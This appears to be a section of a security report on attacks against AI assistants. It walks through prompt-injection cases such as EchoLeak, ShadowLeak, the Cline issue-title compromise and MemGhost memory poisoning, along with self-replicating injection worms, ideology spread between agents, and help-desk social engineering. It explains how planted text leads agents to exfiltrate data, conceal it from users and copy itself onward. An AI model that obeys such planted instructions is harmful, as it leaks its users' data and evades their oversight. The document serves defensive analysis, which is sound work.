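Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how long planted text can last. They used OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent, which loads a set of configuration files into the system prompt whenever it starts. In 90 trials they got an instruction into one of those files and then restarted the agent five times. The text was still there in all 90, and on average the agent carried out the instruction after 78–90% of restarts, depending on how the text had arrived. The attack moved a stranger's message, which should have the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, into the system prompt, which has the highest.

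Criminals don't yet seem to use memory poisoning much. According to Kasabji, most demonstrations so far come from security researchers.

### Text that spreads

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and in 2024 researchers showed that text could spread in a similar way. Their worm, Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, targeted email assistants that automatically indexed incoming mail and retrieved passages from it to draft new messages. The attacker's email included an instruction to repeat its text, so a draft could carry a copy to the next assistant. In the same year Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari demonstrated what they called "prompt infection", in which agents pass such text directly to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an infection can start with another organisation's agent, where the firm that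 receives it can neither see nor control its route.

Zhang and colleagues dismiss the Morris II setting as a toy. In their own experiment, an infected OpenClaw agent shared a chat with a clean one. An attack counted as successful only if the clean agent saved the planted text, ran the attacker's command after a restart, and passed the text on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, and the rate ranged from 40% to 84% across five models. The rate was 82% when the text came in an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, 55% when it came in a chat message, and 51% when it came from a web page. Some agents refused to run the command but still passed the text on, so blocking dangerous commands would not have stopped the spread.

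The experiment followed chains of up to five agents, all on one computer. The paper also forecasts what would happen across 40,000 OpenClaw installations, but the forecast is much weaker evidence because it assumes that every agent meets five others in each round.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. The researchers gave one member of a six-agent programming team an ideology and told it to win over the others. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. (Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.) A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

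The researchers also passed ideologies along chains of up to ten agents, clearing each agent's context window between meetings. If an idea has probability p of being passed on in a meeting, it keeps spreading when each agent meets more than about 1/p others, or more than five at p = 0.2. The ideas often changed as they spread. One about American dominance turned into remarks about the Linux software the agents were running on, which agents then kept repeating. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

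In all of these experiments, the assistants shared a channel such as chat or email. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) removed that channel. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants never exchanged messages and only read and wrote files that their users passed to one another, much as Tarn Lane and Fenwick exchange surveys.

The attacker plants instructions in one file. An assistant that follows them saves a goal to its memory, which might be anything from favouring a brand of cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software. It also sends every document it writes later through a web service the attacker controls, which inserts a copy of the instructions and returns the document. When a colleague's assistant reads that document, it can follow the same instructions and spread them further.

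The researchers ran 36 office and household workflows, each with 3 to 12 assistants, twice for each of four models. They also ran three larger simulations per model, with 30 assistants and three poisoned files. They counted an assistant as infected if the attacker's goal stayed in its memory.

| Model | Assistants infected, 36 workflows | Runs in which a chain reached a fourth assistant | Assistants infected, 30-assistant runs |
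|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The paper describes the chance that a chain reaches at least h assistants as

S(h) = S(1) · pʰ⁻¹

where p is the chance that it continues from one assistant to the next. For Luna, S(1) was 80% and p was 0.71, which gives 57% for two assistants and 40% for three, the same as the observed shares. Luna's chains therefore lose about half their number every two steps. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro p was 0.98, so its chains mostly ended because the simulation did.

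An assistant that read an infected file usually adopted the goal, in 69% of cases for Luna and in all cases for DeepSeek. But only 18–55% of uninfected assistants' file reads, depending on the model, were of infected files, which slowed the spread. In the large runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the busiest fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. At Tarn Lane, a comparable document might be the quotation template, which everyone opens. Clearing one assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because the next infected file it reads can restore the planted text.

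These were simulations in which every assistant in a run used the same model. The attack was also expensive to develop because the researchers tuned it separately for each model. Tuning it for Luna took 4,002 trial jobs, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version depends on the attacker's web service. If a firm blocked unknown outside addresses, the assistants would have to copy the text from memory, and it would degrade at each step. OpenClaw allows connections to such addresses by default.

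Two findings from this summer involve commercial products or their makers' own models. Willison reports that Håkon Måløy got Microsoft's Copilot for Word to copy hidden instructions from a source document into the document it was drafting, which could then infect the next one. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it had found self-replicating prompt injections while training its models against attacks, with no effect outside simulated tool calls. The trade site CBINEWS, in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), describes the simplest example, in which an email told the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email at the end, so the reply contained the instruction too. People often quote whole emails, so a mail filter would be unlikely to block such a reply.

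Copying also makes cleanup harder. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that each copy can become active somewhere else, even after the original sender has lost access. Tarn Lane would have to search its own memories, templates and sent files, and then ask Fenwick to do the same.

### What stays the same

The older parts of the attack surface remain. Attackers can still exploit an unpatched server, a reused password or a malicious attachment as easily as they could before the assistant was installed, so the existing controls are still worth having. A firewall blocks outside access to machines that don't need to be public, and a scanner can still catch a known malicious program, including one that a deceived agent has downloaded. Connectors are ordinary third-party software, so *Agentic AI and Security* recommends asking who wrote them, who maintains them and whether reported flaws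 get fixed.

Richard Werner of the security company TrendAI told IT Pro that access controls, multi-factor authentication, least privilege and network protections remain "highly relevant" against memory poisoning. Several of these work because they don't depend on what a sentence means. If Joan's access token can't open the payroll folder, the assistant can't use that token to open it, whatever instructions an email contains. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, helps less. It stops someone who has stolen Joan's password, but an attacker who writes to the assistant doesn't have to log in, because the assistant already has access.

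Werner also recommends change control and monitoring for unauthorised changes to data. An alert on OpenClaw's configuration files would have revealed the text that Zhang and colleagues planted. Alerts would be less useful for a memory file that the assistant updates every day, because someone would have to read each new note and work out where it came from.

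## What have real attacks on these systems achieved?

Researchers discover most of the attacks on language models reported in the news, and they usually tell the vendor before publishing. So a headline about an assistant leaking its user's email may describe something that has only happened to a test account.

The evidence comes in three grades. In a demonstration, researchers make an attack work on a product, normally against accounts they control. An attempt in the wild is text that someone has planted where real assistants will read it, whether or not any assistant followed it. An attack with confirmed victims has affected people who never agreed to take part. There are many demonstrations, some of them alarming. There are also thousands of attempts in the wild, most of them crude, but confirmed victims of indirect prompt injection are rare.

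### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers an employee's questions using the mail and files that the employee can open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could get data out of it by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

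*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step. The email contained no attachment or malware. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch prompt injection, but it missed the instructions, which the researchers had worded as an ordinary business request to the human recipient. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched for relevant material and put the outsider's email into its context window alongside the employee's internal files. The email led the model to pick out sensitive details and write them into the web address of an image in its answer.

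Microsoft had anticipated this kind of leak. It removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. It also allowed images to load only from approved sites. The attacker's site wasn't approved, but a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other addresses was. The image request therefore went through Teams to the attacker's server, which logged the secret. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee saw a normal answer with, at most, a broken image.

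Security specialists call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they do have to use Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an older attack on Copilot, discovered in February 2024, that did require a click. A phishing email got the assistant to look up sensitive mail and hide it in a link for the user to follow. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had a version that needed no click.

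Microsoft began fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in April 2025 and finished in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, which is accurate only if "weaponized" includes the researchers' own test.

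Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5 ("high"). Both scores measure what an attacker could do with the flaw, not any harm done.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive mail, put its contents in a web address, and visit that address. Because the agent runs on OpenAI's servers, the visit might not be recorded on the user's computer or the employer's network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it. Again, there is no sign of a campaign against real users.

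### The demonstrations of 2026

In January 2026 Miggo Security showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant leak its user's private meetings (The Hacker News, *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites*, 2026). The attacker hid instructions in the event's description, and Gemini followed them when the user asked a harmless question about the week's schedule. It summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a normal reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw. Tarn Lane's assistant also has tools to read a calendar and create meetings (`read_calendar` and `create_meeting`).

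There were more attacks in July. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that had broken AI agents in about ten days and concluded that they had all found the same flaw. That conclusion seems too simple, because at least one of the attacks didn't involve deceiving a language model.

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension through which Anthropic's model reads and operates web pages. It offers nine preset tasks, each started by a click. Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether a person had clicked, so any other extension with access to Claude's web page could fake the click. Claude might then read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker could not supply the wording, because Anthropic had already restricted the extension to its own nine tasks. The flaw is an ordinary programming mistake, and the victim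 must already have installed a hostile extension, but it is more serious here than it would be elsewhere because Claude can reach the user's private data. Manifold rated it high, and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, Manifold said that the faulty code had survived eight updates and was still in the version of 7 July.

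MemGhost, also from July, is a true case of prompt injection. The program writes emails meant to plant a false note in an assistant's memory without any hint of it in the assistant's visible reply. Its makers trained it against a copy of a personal agent, rewarding emails that got the note saved and kept it out of the reply. In one test, the false note was that the user's daily limit for bank transfers had gone up to $10,000. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) gives results for 56 new test cases. The full attack, in which the note also had to change an answer in a later session, worked in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% against an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

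Those rates are for agents working unwatched in the background, and success was generally lower when the user could see the reply. Each run also began with the email already in an inbox the agent reads, so the rates don't account for messages that a spam filter would have stopped. Because these were isolated benchmark runs, MemGhost is weaker evidence about live products than EchoLeak.

In August, researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented PleaseFix, a class of zero-click attacks that affected five browsers with built-in agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the attack on Claude in Chrome sent out the victim's Gmail data and shared their Google Drive after a single request to summarise an inbox.

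Researchers have successfully attacked products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they keep finding new flaws after more than two years of fixes. Their work does not establish whether criminals use these attacks.

### What people have planted on the web

Web pages are public, so they can be searched for planted instructions in a way that private email can't. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion pages a month. Google's staff looked for well-known injection phrases, used the Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most pages with such phrases were articles about prompt injection.

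Much of what remained was harmless or commercial. It included pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests for extra context in summaries, and text promoting one business over its rivals. Some sites had instructions for AI programs to stay away, and one lured them to a page that never finished loading. A few pages tried to steal data. Others contained commands to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google did not find significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

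Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no count, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. A search of page text can't show whether any agent followed the instructions on a page, so it can't confirm the claim in AI News (2026) that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases, and added results from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines. They found 31,206 matches and, after checking them, kept 15,387 as real injections, on 11,722 pages.

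| Purpose of the planted text | Instances | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 | 6,987 |
| Protect personal or copyright material from reuse | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Detect or trap AI programs | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Run a damaging command | 157 | 141 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

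One instance can have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total. If only the last two rows count as serious, about 1% of the instances found were serious. Nine of the 13 data thefts targeted only the assistant's own system prompt. Nearly four-fifths of the planted text came from the sites' own operators, many of whom apparently wanted to keep programs from copying their pages.

In the Common Crawl part alone, 9,676 pages contained an injection, roughly one in 124,000. An assistant that read fifty random pages a day would encounter one about every seven years. But assistants don't choose pages at random, and an attacker would pick pages that assistants are likely to visit.

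In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing planted instructions. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the instructions most often, up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, and so gave the model clues about which parts were headings or hidden comments, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

The two studies are weak evidence that attackers are amateurs, because both searched for known phrases and so mostly found people who use them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections bluntly try to replace the model's task, but they had built their list largely from blunt wording. The EchoLeak email, written as a routine request to a colleague, would probably not have matched any of the phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and neither study had access to mail, calendars or shared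 files, where someone trying to steal a particular firm's documents would start.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that some criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents with this method. That fits Google's forecast that attempts will grow in number and skill, since tools let unskilled people use the method. But the development of these tools doesn't show that anyone has used them to steal.

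### Cline

The best-documented case with confirmed victims began in the public issue tracker of Cline, an open-source programming assistant whose makers claim five million installations. Its code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request). On 21 December 2025, Cline's makers set up Claude to read and respond to each new issue. Their setup copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run commands on the temporary machine where it worked.

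The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days. He reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that when he tested it on his own copy of the project, a title disguised as a technical note got Claude to install software of his choosing in every attempt.

The temporary machine could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had none of the credentials for publishing new versions. But it shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the process that built and published a test version of Cline each night. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place. The nightly process would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. Someone reviewing Claude's access to the code would have found it fairly modest, and a list of sources and sinks would probably not have included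 the cache.

Khan reported all this privately on 1 January 2026. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and received a ticket number. He published his report on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its credentials. The next day an anonymous writer told Khan they had working tokens, and he passed the message on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every token.

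Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install Cline's command-line version. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0. The only changes from the previous release were the version number and an added line that installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Zhang and colleagues infected in their worm experiments. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

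The security firm StepSecurity put downloads in that time at roughly 4,000, and Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations, according to The Hacker News. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) counts each download as a separate machine, which probably overstates the total, since one person or automated build can download a package several times.

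Rizwan calls the impact low because OpenClaw is legitimate software, nobody took user data, and Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. Cline has an incentive to play down the harm, but outsiders can check part of the claim by comparing the two packages. Still, people who wanted a programming assistant also got an agent they hadn't asked for, with full access to their computer.

The thief's exact steps aren't certain. Rizwan explains how an attacker *could* have used an issue title to reach the token, and Khan at first wrote that the way in was unclear. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) later traced the entry to issue 8904, which had an injection in its title. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes Khan as saying that another person found his demonstration in his test repository and used it on Cline. The nightly builds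 had shown signs of tampering between 31 January and 3 February, before his article came out. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the thief got in through prompt injection, though this account remains a reconstruction.

Prompt injection was also only the first step in the attack. The later steps depended on a shared cache, a month of missed warnings and a token deleted by mistake. If Cline had acted on Khan's first message, the incident probably would not have happened.

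### How often, and how bad?

This record is not enough to calculate a rate of successful attacks, because the web studies and demonstrations don't provide the number of attacks or the number of assistants exposed to them.

The true number of victims is probably higher than the known number. A stolen file can leave through a valid account, and with ShadowLeak the traffic didn't have to cross the victim's network. An investigator would have to find one sentence in an old email and realise that a model had acted on it. Microsoft is best placed to know whether anyone exploited EchoLeak, but it is reporting on its own product, and the attack looked much like normal use. The Cline case came to light partly because npm packages are public and Khan was already watching. If someone had used a similar trick to copy one firm's client list, they might have left no evidence.

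The number of *reports*, on the other hand, gives an exaggerated impression. Many come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, and researchers choose the conditions of their tests. One event can also produce a dozen headlines. The vendors had closed EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Gemini calendar flaw by the time most people heard of them, so adding up such reports gives a history of past weaknesses and a poor estimate of how many are open today. (Claude for Chrome, by Manifold's account, was an exception.)

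These cases of indirect injection also leave out damage that agents did with no attacker involved, and attacks in which someone asked the system directly for what they wanted, as when attackers took over Instagram accounts through an automated help desk.

For a firm like Tarn Lane, successful attacks of this kind are probably still uncommon, and the damage from one would probably depend mostly on what the assistant can access and what the attacker wants. The outcome at Cline was mild because whoever held the token chose to install a legitimate program. The same added line could have installed password-stealing software on the computers of everyone who downloaded the package that morning.

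## What happened when attackers simply asked a human help desk and an automated one?

An attacker can contact a help desk, claim to be someone else and ask for access. This can be simpler than disguising an instruction as ordinary text, as the attackers in the EchoLeak and Cline cases had to do. Help desks are vulnerable to this because part of their job is to restore access for people who have lost their usual proof of identity, such as a password or a phone. In August 2023 callers got access this way from a desk with human agents, and in April and May 2026 attackers got it from a desk that used a language model.

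### Clorox and Cognizant

Clorox is an American maker of bleach and other household products. In 2013 it hired the IT company Cognizant to run its employee service desk, which staff called for new passwords, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Most public information about the calls of 11 August 2023 comes from a lawsuit that Clorox filed against Cognizant in California in July 2025. The lawsuit gives Clorox's side of the story, and its claims are still allegations.

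Clorox says it told the agents never to reset a password without confirming who was asking. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), agents were supposed to send callers to MyID, a Clorox tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID wasn't available, the agent had to ask for the caller's MyID username and the name of the caller's manager. After a reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager, which would alert an employee who hadn't requested it. The fallback questions were fairly weak, since an outsider can often find out who someone's manager is, but Clorox alleges that the agents didn't ask any questions at all.

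The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* follows the alleged calls in order:

1. The caller posed as an employee and asked for a new password for Okta, a service for signing in to work applications. The agent asked the caller to connect to Clorox's virtual private network, the encrypted connection for remote staff. The caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both.
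2. The caller said that their Microsoft multi-factor authentication wasn't working, and the agent reset it.
3. In a second call that day, the caller got the Microsoft authentication reset again. In a third, the caller got the Okta credentials reset again.
4. At the caller's request, the desk changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes by text message.
5. The intruder used the account to gather information about Clorox and chose a second employee, who worked in IT security. Two more calls produced authentication resets for that person, whose account had privileged access to the network.

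The complaint includes three partial transcripts, which Reuters described in a report carried by Insurance Journal. In one, the caller says they can't connect without a password, and the agent replies, "So let me provide the password to you". Recordings are much better evidence than memory, but Clorox chose the excerpts. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who isn't involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair assessment would need the full transcripts. She added that if the callers only had to ask, this was negligence, not social engineering. The callers did lie about who they were, but by Clorox's account they needed almost no cover story to get help.

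Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours. It took its systems offline, paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand, and shops ran short of its products for months. It puts the damage at $380 million, including about $49 million for repairs, with most of the rest from lost business. This is a plaintiff's figure, and it covers more than the harm from the phone calls, because Clorox also accuses Cognizant's staff of slowing the recovery by failing to deactivate certain accounts and restore data properly. Clorox has received $100 million from insurers.

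Cognizant's spokesman Jeff DeMarrais replied in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* that Clorox had hired the company for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed. He said Cognizant did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity and called Clorox's defences "inept". He did not address whether the agents had checked who was calling. His criticism of Clorox is partly fair even if every allegation is true, because a handful of phone calls should not be able to stop a large manufacturer's production. Rom Carmel, whose company Apono sells access controls, rejected Cognizant's defence in Security Boulevard but also said companies should cut back the standing access that makes one stolen account so damaging.

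Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* on 25 March 2026 that a judge had dismissed the misrepresentation claim and let most of the case continue. That ruling doesn't establish that the agents gave out the passwords. Cognizant's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its financial report for the quarter that ended on 31 March 2026, describes several lawsuits but not this one. In it, Cognizant says it doesn't expect the claims it leaves out to seriously harm its finances.

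It is also uncertain who the callers were. Press reports name Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for deceiving help desks, but according to The Record, no group has claimed responsibility for the attack. Clorox has blacked out significant parts of the complaint and has never confirmed whether the attackers used ransomware.

### Meta's support assistant

High Touch Support was an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts on Instagram, which Meta owns. A user could describe the problem and ask for a password reset link by email. Meta explains in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, that the system failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Anyone could therefore name an account, give their own email address and receive a link to reset its password.

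Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method that pro-Iranian hackers released on Telegram. The attacker made their connection appear to come from near the target's home town, requested a password reset, and chose to chat with the assistant. They told it to link the account to a new email address, and it sent that address a one-time code to reset the password. Meta describes a link instead of a code, but in both versions the message went to an address that the account's owner had never registered.

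The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. It lists 20,225 people as affected, including 30 in Maine. The Decoder rounded the 44 days up to "nearly seven weeks", and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* called the abuse "months-long".

Meta's figure of 20,225 accounts is a maximum, although both outlets reported it as "at least" 20,225. It covers accounts that had their password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication, and were "likely accessed" by an outsider. Meta told Nebraska that some of these logins may have been by the real owners, who had used the tool as intended. The count leaves out any accounts whose passwords attackers reset without managing to log in, so the tool may have sent more than 20,225 links to strangers.

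The hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member with pro-Iranian images. SecurityWeek also lists the account of the cosmetics chain Sephora. The hackers claimed to have taken several short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. For ordinary users, the main risk was to privacy, because whoever logged in could read their direct messages and see their date of birth and contact details. Meta says it doesn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers viewed.

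Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled every reset link sent through the faulty route. It required a security check before anyone could log in to an account that might be affected, and told the owners of those accounts to choose new passwords. In its letter, Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other services.

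### Was the chatbot tricked?

*Gizmodo*, *Krebs on Security* and *this week in security* all wrote that hackers had "tricked" the chatbot. Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path", which would need a different repair than a chatbot that can be tricked.

The model had to turn a user's message into a tool call asking for a reset link for a certain account to go to a certain address. The software behind it then had to decide whether to send the link. If E(a) is the set of email addresses registered to account a, the software should have sent a link to address e only when

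e ∈ E(a)

According to Meta, this comparison didn't work. The attackers lied by claiming accounts that weren't theirs, but a screenshot of the method shows someone saying they have been hacked and asking for a code at a new address, which is roughly what a real victim would write. The model couldn't have distinguished an attacker from a victim by the wording, and there is no sign that anyone had to persuade it to break a rule. A request typed by an attacker counts as direct prompt injection under a broad definition, but here sending reset links was the assistant's job.

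The missing address check is an ordinary software flaw. If a web form had passed the same account and address to the same code, the link would have gone to the same stranger. A human agent using a "send link" button connected to that code would also have sent it there, unless they checked the address themselves. The system was another confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it had permission to send reset links for every account and used that permission for people who had no rights to those accounts.

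The attackers didn't need to deceive Meta's bot, because the system had no working address check. Such a check would have rejected the attacker's address every time, however persuasive the message. If the cause had been a model that was easy to deceive, Meta could have trained it to be more suspicious, but that would have reduced successful attacks without ruling them out. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. That may be true, but this incident is poor evidence of how easily people can deceive language models.

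Meta has an interest in calling the fault a bug, since a bug sounds easier to repair than an assistant that gives accounts away, and no outsider has published an inspection of the code. Its planned repair does fit its explanation, because it concerns the address check and not the model. Still, "functioned as intended" is a generous description, given that the product sent strangers the means to take over accounts. The chat may also have made the flaw easier to reach. Many password reset pages let users choose only among addresses already on file, whereas someone in a chat can type any address. Meta hasn't explained how the bug arose, but its engineers may have written the recovery code with such a page in mind and not expected it to receive a new address.

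### What two-factor authentication did

Reports also differ on what happened to accounts with two-factor authentication. According to *this week in security*, the flaw allowed password resets only on accounts without it. The hackers said that their method failed against accounts that had it, but did not say at which step. In the letter to Nebraska, Meta described the protection as applying later, at login. It said the faulty check let an attacker receive a link and reset the password, then log in if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication.

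Two-factor authentication protected accounts from takeover, although it may not have prevented the password reset. The finding about takeover is fairly reliable because Meta and the attackers agree on it.

Multi-factor authentication did not stop the intruder at Clorox because, according to the complaint, the service desk reset it along with the password. A second factor gives little protection when the service desk can reset both for a caller whose identity it hasn't verified.

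### The two desks compared

These cases don't show whether people or software make a safer help desk. Clorox's desk served one company's staff, and a reset there could let an attacker into the company's network, while each reset on Instagram exposed one person's account and any services linked to it. Both cases became public because the attackers succeeded, and nobody has published how many impostors Cognizant's agents turned away or how many bad requests Meta's assistant refused, so neither desk's failure rate is known.

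| | Clorox's service desk, 2023 (as alleged) | Instagram's support assistant, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what should have checked identity | An agent following a written procedure | Code comparing email addresses |
| Known extent | At least five calls, two employees' accounts | Up to 20,225 accounts |
| Time to discovery | Three hours | 44 days |
| First response | Clorox took its systems offline | Meta disabled the tool |
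| Public evidence of the requests | Three partial call transcripts | The hackers' video and screenshots |

Every request to Clorox's help desk took an agent's time and gave that agent a chance to become suspicious. Employees rarely lose the same login twice in a day, so a more alert agent might have stopped the third call. The Instagram flaw worked the same way on every account without two-factor authentication. Meta's maximum figure for affected accounts averages about 460 a day, though the company hasn't published daily figures and the attacks may have come in bursts.

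Once the instructions for attacking Meta's tool were on Telegram, someone with no skill at deceiving people could copy them. But they worked only against Meta, and stopped working when it turned the tool off. The phone method spreads more slowly because it needs a convincing caller, but it can work on any help desk whose agents skip the checks. Insurance Journal names Clorox as one of several large companies that Scattered Spider attacked in August 2023, and Security Boulevard reports that the group was targeting retailers and insurers two years later.

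Clorox's detection time of three hours and Meta's of 44 days are hard to compare, because Clorox noticed an intruder in its network, not the false calls. The emails to the employee and the manager might have exposed the calls sooner, but Clorox says the agents never sent them. Meta hasn't explained how it discovered the attacks. It did so on the day word of the method began to spread on Telegram, during a weekend when hackers were defacing famous accounts, so publicity probably contributed. If the attackers had kept the method secret, they might have been able to use it for longer.

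Clorox had updated its instructions by January 2023, and its service desk manager met weekly with Cognizant's managers about the rules. If the allegations are true, agents were still skipping the checks that August. Meta could stop the attacks on its assistant in a day by disabling it, and a corrected address check will apply to every later request without anyone having to remember it. Without the assistant, however, recovering a locked Instagram account can take weeks, according to the security blog Cybersecguru, which Krebs on Security quotes.

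Clorox has recordings of what the callers asked for and how the agents replied, and a jury may eventually hear them in full. Meta's records let it identify the accounts and cancel the links. They apparently don't show who made each request, since Meta can't tell some of the attackers from owners who had forgotten their passwords.

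## Is deceiving a language model like deceiving an employee?

Clorox says its service desk gave passwords to callers who lied about who they were. Organisations have studied that kind of deception for decades, and if prompt injection is another form of it, much of what they have learned should apply to software too. The comparison goes back at least to October 2023, when Nathan Hamiel published a post titled "Prompt Injection is Social Engineering Applied to Applications". Kellogg (2024) took it up in *Application Phishing* because programmers kept comparing prompt injection with SQL injection and expecting a similar fix. OpenAI has since adopted it in *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for users that defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI.

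### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attackers could add a direct instruction to a Wikipedia article, and models often followed it. As models got better at ignoring such instructions, attackers began adding reasons to follow them.

The example is an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and lists a few tasks, one of which involves an employee's name and address. It then claims that the recipient's assistant is authorised to process employee profiles and should submit the details to a "compliance" system. In the test, the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's mail and check every source that might contain information about a new employee process.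 This request suited the attacker because it encouraged the agent to follow up whatever it found. The attack worked 50% of the time, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts.

To stop this email, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the information needed to do so. OpenAI therefore compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker or make threats, and the employer expects some of them to succeed, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls should apply to a person in the agent's position, and build those controls for the agent.

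### The objection

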